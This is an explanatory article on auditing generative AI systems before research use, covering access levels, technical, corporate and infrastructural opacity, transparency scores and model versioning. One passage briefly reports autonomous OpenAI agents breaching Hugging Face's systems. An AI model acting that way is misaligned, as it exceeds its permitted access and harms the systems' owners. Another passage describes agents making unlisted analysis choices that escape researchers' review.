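# Auditing a generative AI system before using it in research, and what can be learned about closed models

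## What a pre-use audit is and what it examines

A pre-use audit is a documented assessment, made before a study begins, of whether an AI system is fit for a particular role in that study. Generative AI systems produce text, code or images in response to instructions. Most contain a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large body of text to compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Researchers use these systems to sort documents into categories, stand in for survey respondents, write analysis software and sometimes run whole studies. Many are commercial products, and the companies that sell them keep their workings private. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite surveys that found researchers commonly use LLMs, and in many cases increasingly so, but they found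 little guidance on when this use is appropriate.

A research team might want to know which of two parties speaks with more hostility in parliament. It has 100,000 speeches, far too many to read, so it plans to send each one to a commercial model with a short definition of hostility, collect a one-word label (hostile or not) and compare the share of hostile speeches in the two parties. The team cannot look inside the model. If the model labels one party's speeches hostile more readily when both parties are equally harsh, the study will report a difference that does not exist. An audit has to address that possibility and several others. The company might replace the model halfway through the job, the training data might have included the speeches or someone's published codings of them, or the model might fail badly on some rare type of speech that a small test would miss.

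### How a commercial model answers a request

The team's program sends a user prompt, here the definition of hostility followed by one speech. The provider's servers check the account and route the request to some version of the model. The software around the model, which Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) call the harness in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, then assembles everything the model will process: the user prompt, any earlier conversation, descriptions of available tools, and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the provider or from whoever built the application. The model uses its weights, typically tens to hundreds of billions of numbers fixed in training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment) from this text. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation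 repeats until the answer is complete. Settings such as the temperature control how random the choice is. Some systems generate long hidden reasoning before the answer. Some also call tools, and the harness then runs a web search or a script and adds the result to the text. Filters may block or alter the answer before the team receives it.

A label of "hostile" therefore depends on the whole arrangement. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divided the chain into nine layers and measured how much the arrangement matters. They sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API (application programming interface, which programs use to send requests) and the chat website. Across nine sets of test questions, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.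 Some gaps were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the chat website on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On a test of social bias, the same model scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lower on the chat website. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap, and changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy.

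Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from different models and not from the layers around them. The ambiguity hardly matters for someone planning a study, because a researcher who tries out twenty speeches in the chat window and then sends 100,000 through the API may well be using a different system from the one they tested.

### Closed models, open weights and four kinds of access

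Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as closed if outsiders cannot get its weights and can reach it only through an API or something similar. This broader definition suits research, since a team with 100,000 speeches to process will use an API rather than a browser.

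Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model and obtain its whole probability distribution for any input. The user can then save a fixed copy, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. A team loses part of the advantage if it rents the model instead of running it itself. Dunn and colleagues point out that several companies host open-weight models behind an API, and their customers again rely on someone else's software and hardware.

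What an auditor can learn about a system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, each of which would have its own use in the speech study.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A use in the speech study |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Have the model label speeches that people have already labelled, and count the disagreements |
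| Grey-box | Also some intermediate information, such as output probabilities | Check whether the labels with low probability are the ones human readers dispute |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the model's internal states) and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Test whether an internal trace of the speaker's party influences the label |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, training data, source code, deployment details, results of internal tests | Search the training data for the speeches |

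Black-, grey- and white-box access differ by degree. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, put them on a numbered scale. Level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds the model's raw scores or log probabilities, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer, and higher levels continue inward layer by layer. Outside-the-box access concerns the system's history and surroundings, so an auditor can have it with or without the other kinds. Someone who downloads an open-weight model with secret training data has white-box access but very little outside-the-box access.

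A researcher who pays to use a closed model has black-box access. If the API returns token probabilities, this moves slightly towards grey-box access, and the developer's published documentation provides limited outside-the-box access. Even invited investigators may get little more, and a university team should not expect better terms than theirs. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation carried out after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted it in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

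### What separates an audit from a benchmark, a disclosure or a developer's test

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process in which an auditor obtains evidence about what an organisation or system does, evaluates it, and reports to the people with a stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues' definition includes a criterion, because their auditor gives assurance that a claim is accurate or that an applicable standard has been met. In a pre-use audit, the criterion comes from the study. The speech team might require that the model's labels agree with those of trained readers to a stated degree, and equally well for both parties. The team is only partly independent. It owes nothing to the company, but it has planned a study around the model and wants the model to pass, which is a good reason to write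 down the pass mark before running any test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An auditor may use the score as evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether it is relevant to the task at hand. A high score on a public test of hate-speech detection would not settle whether a model can recognise hostility in parliament, where insults are often elaborate and formally polite. The score also applies only to the configuration that produced it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, makes the same point about judgements that a system is ready for use. They hold for a particular configuration and scope of delegation, and changing the model, prompt or interface can alter the behaviour they were based on. There is also no settled way to run benchmarks. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft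 guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Disclosure statements record what researchers did. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed reporting checklist showing that all requests went through one gateway, OpenRouter, with version 2.15.0 of OpenAI's Python client, and that each request was separate from the others. Dunn and colleagues declare that they used named versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help draft and copy-edit their article, check its references and write the code for its figures. An auditor needs such facts because a test result is of no use later without a record of the configuration that produced it. But researchers can disclose all of this fully and honestly and still have labels that are mostly wrong.

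A predeployment audit in research takes place before the study, possibly long after the system's release. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "predeployment" in the more usual sense, for evaluation before a system is released to users, which tends to concentrate on technical benchmarks, risk analysis and the norms of the field. The developer's tests are a poor substitute for an audit by the researcher. Casper and colleagues found that developers mostly evaluated proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively, and Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest when a company decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell. The developer is also unlikely to have tested this definition of hostility on these speeches.

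*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes more generally that testing before deployment cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings. This is less of a problem for the speech team than for a developer, who has to guess what millions of users will type. The team already has all 100,000 speeches the model will process and can draw its test sample from them, but it loses this advantage if the model changes.

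A pre-use audit, which judges whether a system is fit for scientific use, belongs to the application layer of a three-layer scheme that Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023 for auditing language models. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extended the scheme to generative AI in general. Governance audits examine the company, including its procedures, lines of responsibility and records of how it built the model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release, for instance its performance, its robustness and how easily outsiders can extract training data from it. Application audits examine products built on the model, and continue over time, to check their legal compliance and effects. Findings at each layer inform work at the others.

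Under the 2024 blueprint, governance audits require privileged access to documents, facilities and staff, which ordinary customers do not have. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, concludes that those who build on hosted models should focus on the application, where they can observe and measure failures. Brundage and colleagues, however, hold that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A research team can measure how well the model's labels agree with human readers without access to the company, but it must trust the company not to change the model before the job is done.

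### On and off the data path

How much there is to audit depends on where the model is used in the analysis. Dunn and colleagues define the data path as the sequence of operations that turns a study's declared inputs into the results under evaluation. A model is on the path when data pass through it as the analysis runs, and off the path when it produces something durable, usually code, that then processes the data. Their test is whether someone can rerun the published analysis, from inputs to results, without calling any model. They give the example of a routine task in biology, filtering a file of genetic sequences by length. A model told to output every sequence that is long enough is on the path, while a model told to write and run a filtering script, without reading the file itself, is off it.

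Writing code is thus the clearest off-path use. The script may contain mistakes, but colleagues can read it, test it against known answers and archive it, as they would if a person had written it. Auditing this use therefore mostly means auditing the script. Dunn and colleagues worry that researchers will accept code they have not read. If the script calls a model at run time, a model is back on the path.

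Labelling is on the path, and the speech study fails the rerun test, because the study's claim is about speeches and the step from speeches to labels needs the model. If the team published its 100,000 labels, anyone could repeat the comparison of the parties without the model, but not the labelling itself. Dunn and colleagues define the path relative to a paper's claims, which leaves some room for argument about where it begins, but declaring the labels to be the inputs would not make them more accurate. The team could also move the model off the path by having it write a script that counts hostile phrases. The script's results would be easy to reproduce, but it would probably be a poor measure because it would miss sarcasm and count hostile phrases that the speaker was only quoting. Dunn and colleagues accept on-path use where a fixed and inspectable procedure cannot readily do the job,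 as is the case with much classification.

They do not discuss simulated survey respondents, but the case is clear under their test, because the model's replies are the data and there would be no results without the model. Simulated replies are also harder to check than labels. A person can check the label a model gives a speech by reading the same speech, but there is no source text for an invented respondent's replies. The auditor has to compare them with replies from real people, even though the researchers may have hoped to do without real respondents.

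An agent is an LLM and harness set up to pursue a task with some independence. In an autonomous study, it may choose the data, write the code, run it and interpret the output. It is on the data path as long as it decides each step at run time. If researchers record the steps and commit them as a fixed pipeline, the published calculation passes the rerun test, but rerunning it doesn't show how the steps were chosen. Dunn and colleagues warn that an agent may make a long series of reasonable, data-dependent decisions, such as which records to drop or which statistical test to use, that nobody will ever list. An investigator can also keep prompting until a welcome result turns up, and the final code will still rerun perfectly. If an agent ran the speech study, the team would need a log of every definition of hostility it tried before settling on one.

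## What is hidden: technical, corporate and infrastructural opacity

No one can fully explain why the speech team's model classified a particular speech as hostile. The company that trained it could say whether the training data included parliamentary transcripts, but it may choose not to. Records of the instructions, filters and software that handled a request on a given afternoon may be split among several firms, none of which has them all. These gaps need different remedies, and some matter much less to the study than others.

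### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Opacity is a person's lack of the knowledge needed to judge how a system produces its outputs. This definition follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and he argued that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand computations of such speed and complexity.

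The definition ties opacity to a person and a moment, and the word "relevant" also ties it to a purpose, so the same system can be transparent enough for one study and too opaque for another. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader counts a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include. The speech team would consider it highly relevant whether the model makes the same errors on both parties, but not how much electricity its training consumed. An environmental researcher studying the same model would care about the electricity instead.

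*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) also found differences by role in a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 who work on AI policy. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, chiefly accuracy and privacy. But 53% of the builders said that current practices reflected their needs very well, against 28% of the users, and priorities changed with the scenario the researchers described. The percentages are rough because the respondents came from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts. A research team is partly a builder and partly a user, since it builds on the model but, like any user, depends on the provider's documents.

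Humphreys' definition does not specify why a person lacks the knowledge. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons, with examples such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, an essay from June 2026, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone gives a remedy for each. When a company is keeping a secret, someone should ask whether its reasons are sound. When the audience lacks training, an expert can interpret for them. When a system is too complex to explain fully, its makers can still disclose a good deal about it.

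Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts of opacity look for its cause in the person, for instance in missing skills or the limits of human nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limits. His argument is compatible with defining opacity relative to a person, because the way a machine works can be the reason that a particular person does not know something.

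### The three layers

A team can address technical illiteracy by hiring a statistician, but secrecy and complexity are harder to deal with. They also do not fully describe what is hidden from users of a hosted model, because its answers pass through software and firms outside the neural network. For hosted models, it is therefore more useful to distinguish technical, corporate and infrastructural opacity.

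Technical opacity is what remains even with full access, because the computation is too complex to follow. A researcher cannot trace, for example, how billions of weights led the model to label one speech "hostile" and another "not". Disclosure cannot remove this opacity, though better methods of interpreting networks could. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. In the first case, an expert may understand every type of operation in a network but not have time to trace all its connections before a newer version replaces it. In the second, nobody can identify what the network's layers mean or how they relate to the task. Even with a complete explanation of the network, the team would still not know which documents had shaped it, or whether that network was the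 one answering its requests.

Corporate opacity exists when a company chooses not to disclose what it knows, such as the training data, the number of weights, the results of internal tests or the dates of changes. The company could disclose this information at any time, and a court or legislature could force it to. Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care such as rehabilitation. The company fought for years to limit disclosure, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials and information about its internal AI review board. Full disclosure by a provider would not remove technical opacity or reveal what the provider does not know about its own suppliers and resellers.

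Infrastructural opacity concerns the chain that delivers an answer: hosting, routing, hidden prompts, filters, tools and suppliers. Removing it usually takes several organisations, because each typically sees only the components it manages, as Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. If all of them kept complete logs and shared them, the team would know exactly what handled each speech, but not why the network produced the label or what the developer had trained it on.

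The layers overlap because technical and corporate opacity are defined by why something is unknown (complexity or choice), while infrastructural opacity is defined by what is unknown. A hidden system prompt is infrastructural because it is part of the delivery chain, and corporate because the provider knows its exact wording and withholds it. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, also falls under both layers if the host doesn't disclose it. In either case, the provider or host could supply the missing information in a short reply.

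### Five arrangements that test the division

The speech team could obtain its labels in several ways, each leaving a different mix of unknowns. The table also includes an engineer at the provider, to show how much the unknowns depend on who is asking.

| Arrangement | Technical opacity | Corporate opacity | Infrastructural opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the team's own machines | Full | Training data, internal tests | Almost none |
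| The same model, rented from a third-party host | Full | The same, plus whatever the host withholds | The host's software, numerical precision and filters |
| Fully open model with published training data, run locally | Full | Almost none | Almost none |
| Closed model, as seen by the provider's own engineer | Full | Little | Parts that other teams and outside firms run |
| Research software that does not name its model | Full | Secrets of both the software maker and the model provider | The software's hidden prompts and the provider's whole chain |

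If the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can rule out a silent update, but it usually cannot search the training data for its speeches. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

If the team rents the same model from a host, infrastructural opacity returns, because the host might quantize the weights or add its own instructions. Unlike customers of a closed model, however, the team can run the public weights itself on some of the speeches and compare the results with the host's.

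A fully open model removes most corporate opacity. Mozilla's report mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The team could search such data for its speeches, although nobody could read the whole collection. The network is no easier to follow than a closed one of the same size. The team would still face infrastructural opacity if it rented the model from a secretive host.

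An engineer at the provider may be able to look up the system prompt and the training data, but Cofone notes that even a system's builders often cannot say why a specific input produced a specific output. How much of the chain the engineer can see also depends on their position in it. In an example from Neumann and Singh, a content-moderation service looks like a single component from outside, but people inside can see that it consists of a model, filters, review queues and layers of customisation.

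Research software that does not name its underlying model is the worst case for an auditor. According to *The invisible orchestrator* (Sampaio, 2025), the three most widely used packages for qualitative analysis, NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, all summarise and classify text with GPT models, but users do not know exactly which ones. Two researchers could run the same version of MAXQDA and get different results because the underlying model had changed between runs. The software makers could name the model in one line of documentation, but users would still lack the information that OpenAI does not disclose about it.

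Corporate opacity can also occur without technical opacity. For example, a firm could sell a hostility detector that counts words from a secret list, and anyone who saw the list would fully understand how the detector works.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures corporate opacity by counting what developers publish. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build products. The latest edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Each indicator awards one point for a specific disclosure, such as the size of the training data or the default system prompt.

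Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index team compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with an AI agent searching alongside the human researchers. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

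The mean score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight with closed models, although two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26.

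The mean was 17 points lower than in 2024, though still 4 points higher than in 2023. Part of the fall must reflect a harder test, since Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

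The total is of limited use to the speech team because it gives water consumption the same weight as the sources of the training data. The individual indicators are more informative. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the data used to evaluate the model. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points for the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages. All 13 published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models. The scores apply to flagship models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so a team using a newer model would have to check that model's documentation.

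OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources that went into their models. IBM earned all 34, which suggests that the others could have published much more. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that companies may regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. The EU's AI Act may encourage openness, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected to see the effect in later editions.

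Companies often defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk of gaming, in which people manipulate a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that these concerns can also mask self-serving behaviour. In his essay, Cofone explains that the gaming argument works only when people can easily change what the system measures without making a real improvement. Gaming would be a weak reason to refuse the speech team, since nobody can rewrite speeches already delivered. Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to publishing an entire training set, but a much less convincing reason to withhold error rates, which, as Cofone points out, a company can report without revealing its code or model design.

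### What happens between request and answer

Infrastructural opacity is harder to score because some of what a customer needs to know may not be held by any single company. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the problem as a directed graph. Each node is a dataset or a model, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's maker used the first to produce it. All the nodes upstream of a component are its ancestors. An organisation usually knows the parents of its own component, and perhaps the grandparents. If it can see *m* steps up the graph, it cannot see interactions among ancestors more than *m* steps away.

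Suppose the speech team buys a specialised hostility classifier. The vendor made it by fine-tuning (training further) a general model on 20,000 labelled speeches from a data supplier. The vendor does not know that the supplier generated the labels with an older model, or that the general model's developer had also used the older model's outputs in training. If the older model was biased against one party, that bias has entered the classifier through both the general model and the labels. When the vendor tests the classifier on more labels from the same supplier, the classifier and the labels share the same mistakes, so the score looks excellent despite them.

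Testing the finished product would not reveal this history. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients blended into a soup, unlike Lego bricks, which stay distinct when joined. Different sets of upstream steps can yield final components with identical behaviour, so an auditor who sees only outputs cannot in general work back to those steps. Control is also dispersed. If a developer alters a base model, a downstream firm may be unable to restore the old behaviour by changing its own part. Hopkins and colleagues also found that explanations of a system's decisions became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer and wider.

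Each use of the system involves further components. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model composes a reply on that assumption. The case ends in a formal report, though the employee was only momentarily stressed. An auditor who examined only the open-weight model would miss the cause, because the outside service classified the case before the model received it.

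Hosted services also do work that customers pay for but cannot see. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much hidden reasoning four of OpenAI's models generate. For every token of the answer, o3 generated about 25 hidden tokens and o3-mini about 46. An o3 customer therefore sees roughly 4% of the text. Sun and colleagues warn that a provider could inflate the token count or quietly use a cheaper model. They argue from incentives and do not show that any provider has done so, but customers would find it hard to check. The small neural networks that Sun and colleagues trained to predict the length of another model's reasoning came within 25% of the true length less than 30% of the time.

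Providers have ordinary reasons for hiding this work. According to Sun and colleagues, raw reasoning is long and messy, competitors could copy it, and hiding it lets developers replace models, prompts and tools without changing what the customer sees. Such replacements are a hazard for a study under way. Sampaio has the same worry about GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which selects a sub-model for each request and decides whether to search the web. Showing customers the full reasoning would reduce infrastructural opacity but would not remove technical opacity, since the network also generates the reasoning text.

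### Whether reliability can replace understanding

One objection is that scientists have always used instruments they do not understand. Humphreys himself calls it a long-standing question whether users must know what happens between an instrument's input and output to trust what it displays. Tools other than AI are opaque too. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, which reports a study of ecology and conservation, mentions wildlife trackers that supply processed locations without the raw data, and survey companies that reveal little about how they select respondents. Sampaio concedes that users of the statistics packages SPSS and Stata do not know exactly what procedures the software carries out.

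In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this idea into a position they called computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Researchers can establish reliability without following the computation step by step. They can check the program and compare its output with known cases, test whether results hold when the assumptions change, look at the method's past successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement.

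Another philosopher, Eamon Duede, has defended opaque models in scientific discovery on different grounds. If a neural network helps mathematicians notice a pattern and they go on to prove a theorem about it, the theorem depends on the proof, so the network's opacity does no harm. The same defence would apply if the speech team used the model to pick out fifty striking speeches and based any conclusion on their own reading of them. It does not apply to the main comparison of the parties, because nobody will read all 100,000 speeches and the labels themselves are the evidence.

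For the labels, the team has to rely on an argument like Durán and Formanek's, which is strong against technical opacity. If the model agrees closely with trained readers on a large random sample, and equally well for both parties, the team can use the labels without knowing how the network arrives at them. But a record of success supports a new result only if the same process produced both. Suppose the team tests the model on 500 speeches in March, finds 92% agreement with its readers, and has the model label the other 99,500 in April. If the provider changes the model or its hidden instructions in between, the 92% was measured on a system that labelled none of the April speeches. The figure would still be some evidence, since successive versions may behave alike, but the team could not say how much.

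Sampaio describes the difference as one between static and dynamic opacity. Version 31 of SPSS will perform the same calculation in two years as it does now, and a researcher who distrusts a later version can go back to it. GPT-4o, by contrast, was the name of a service that its provider kept adjusting. Sampaio overstates the case when he concludes that replication has become impossible in principle, since he also recommends checking important findings with more stable, open models. Conventional software can change without warning too. A commenter on his essay recalled a curve-fitting program that began to give different standard deviations. The commenter compared it with their own programs and discovered that its makers had switched to another method of estimation without noting this in the printout. Someone who suspects a similar change in a closed model can compare new outputs with old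 ones, but cannot rerun the earlier version once the provider has withdrawn it.

Technical opacity, which nobody can fully remove, therefore matters least to the speech team as long as it can test the labels. Corporate opacity is more serious where it hides something that could spoil the test, such as training data that contained the codings the team is using as reference labels. Infrastructural opacity makes it harder to generalize from the speeches the team has checked to the rest, because the model may change unnoticed between the test and the full run. A saved copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem, although it is just as difficult to understand as a closed one. A team that uses a closed model needs separate evidence that the system has not changed.

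## Which scientific conclusions a closed model can support

How much a team needs to know about a closed model depends on what the team wants to conclude. To report that the model labelled a certain speech hostile on 3 March, the team needs only a saved copy of the answer. But if it reports that the model labels speeches about as well as trained readers do, it is also predicting how well the model will label speeches that nobody has checked. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies now offer them, rarely support such predictions.

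### Three problems for inference

They argue that three kinds of research on language models rest on assumptions that are hard to check in a closed model. Evaluation measures what a model does with given inputs, comparison sets the evaluations of two or more models side by side, and interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does.

Providers can change or withdraw a closed model, so researchers cannot assume that its past answers are a guide to its future ones. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Researchers also cannot assume that the behaviour they observe in a closed product comes from the language model, because they cannot separate the model's effects from those of the software around it (the credit assignment problem). Finally, some questions require more than text, such as the probabilities of different answers, but a closed model may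 return only text (the information restriction problem).

The more a conclusion depends on these assumptions, the less a closed model can support it. The table shows how Michaelov and colleagues judged six goals, with an example of each.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | At least one system recognised a politely worded insult | Yes | Yes |
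| Generating solutions that others can verify | A system writes a proof that a proof checker accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | A model agrees with trained readers on 92% of speeches | Only in principle, if someone solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparison | One model labels speeches more accurately than another | Only in principle, with versioning and credit assignment solved | Yes |
| Interpretation from behaviour | A model's answers suggest that it treats the speaker's party as a sign of hostility | Only in principle, with all three problems solved | Yes |
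| Interpretation from internal mechanisms | Certain internal signals carry the speaker's party through to the label | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

An existence proof only has to show that some system did something at least once, so it remains valid even if the system has since changed. This is often enough for research on harms, where a single dangerous answer from a popular chatbot is worth knowing about. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, point out that one failure does not show that language models cannot do a task. The task may be too hard only for the model tested, the provider's training may make the model refuse, or the prompt may be poor.

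The speech study doesn't fit neatly into the table because its conclusion is about two parties, and the model is only an instrument. Argyle and colleagues recommend that researchers state their target of inference, since it determines what they have to validate. Here the team has to show that the labels are accurate enough, which is a modest form of evaluation limited to one definition of hostility and 100,000 known speeches. The team need not claim that the model detects hostility well in general.

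### Whether a dated version name is enough

Providers often let customers request a dated version of a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had versions from May, August and November 2024, and a customer who asked only for GPT-4o might get a different one after each release. Naming the date removes this source of change. Michaelov and colleagues say that to solve the versioning problem, a provider would have to let users choose the exact version, keep it available long enough for most comparisons, and give trustworthy assurances that it was doing both. They knew of no provider that met all these conditions.

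Anthropic offers some assurance of continued access. In August 2025, its *Model Deprecations* promised that a model would stay available for at least a year after launch, with at least six months' notice before retirement. That is ample time to label 100,000 speeches, but a reader who tried to repeat the labelling three years after publication would probably be too late. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models but normally stops offering them to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. It was retired in January 2026, but paying customers can still use it because, Anthropic explains, many users and researchers find it particularly compelling. A research team can't count on the same exception for the model it used.

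The hardware, numerical precision and surrounding software can also change while the version name stays the same, and the customer has to take the provider's word that the name still refers to the same system.

The speech team can avoid most of the problem by checking the labels after the job instead of relying on an earlier test. Once the model has labeled all 100,000 speeches, trained readers could label a random 500 of them without seeing the model's answers. If the provider switched models halfway through, the sample would contain labels from both in roughly the right proportions, so the rate of agreement would still be a fair estimate for the whole set. Michaelov and colleagues hold that findings from a closed model reliably apply only to the particular runs that produced them. That is enough for comparing the parties, because the team only needs these labels to be right.

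A trial beforehand is still worthwhile, since it could save the team from paying for 100,000 bad labels.

### Treating the whole product as the object of study

It can be hard to distinguish a model from the software around it, as events at Anthropic in spring 2026 illustrate. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes that affected different users at different times, while the model weights and the API stayed the same. In one of these changes, on 16 April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to be less verbose. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made the assistant worse at coding, and removed it four days later. The company's own tests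 had at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported. A researcher who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code that week might have blamed the model for the effects of the instruction.

Researchers can limit their claims to the product as a whole. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for evaluation and comparison as long as the product stays the same, although in their summary table they are slightly stricter and require the credit assignment problem to be solved before any comparison. With such claims, researchers cannot explain why one product does better than another. The speech team, for example, could not claim that larger models are better at recognising parliamentary insults, because it would not know what else differed between the products it had tried.

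The team doesn't need such claims. If a filter refuses to process speeches that contain slurs, the labels for those speeches are missing whichever component was responsible. Studying the product as a whole therefore avoids having to work out which component caused a result, but it makes versions harder to track. A product has more parts than the model inside it and can change more often, as Claude Code did while its model's weights stayed the same. The API is probably the safer choice for a long job, since the changes to Claude Code did not affect it.

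### What text output cannot measure

A model's next-token probabilities also give the probability of a whole sentence. For a sentence made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is the product

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To test whether a model can produce grammatical text, researchers compare the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model passes if the grammatical one is more probable. This cannot be done from text output alone.

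Michaelov and colleagues give another example, this one about physical knowledge. Marissa forgot to bring her pillow camping, so she fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual but workable filling, while water would be impossible. The model's most likely answer may be neither word, so researchers need to compare the probabilities of the two directly. If "leaves" had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "water" 1 in a million, even a thousand sampled answers would probably include neither.

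Researchers could ask a closed model which of two sentences is grammatical, but that tests its ability to answer questions about language. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so closed models may look better than they should. Asking a model how confident it is has a similar weakness, because its stated confidence may not match the probabilities it computed. Some APIs return probabilities for the answer the model gave. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives users the probability of any token they choose.

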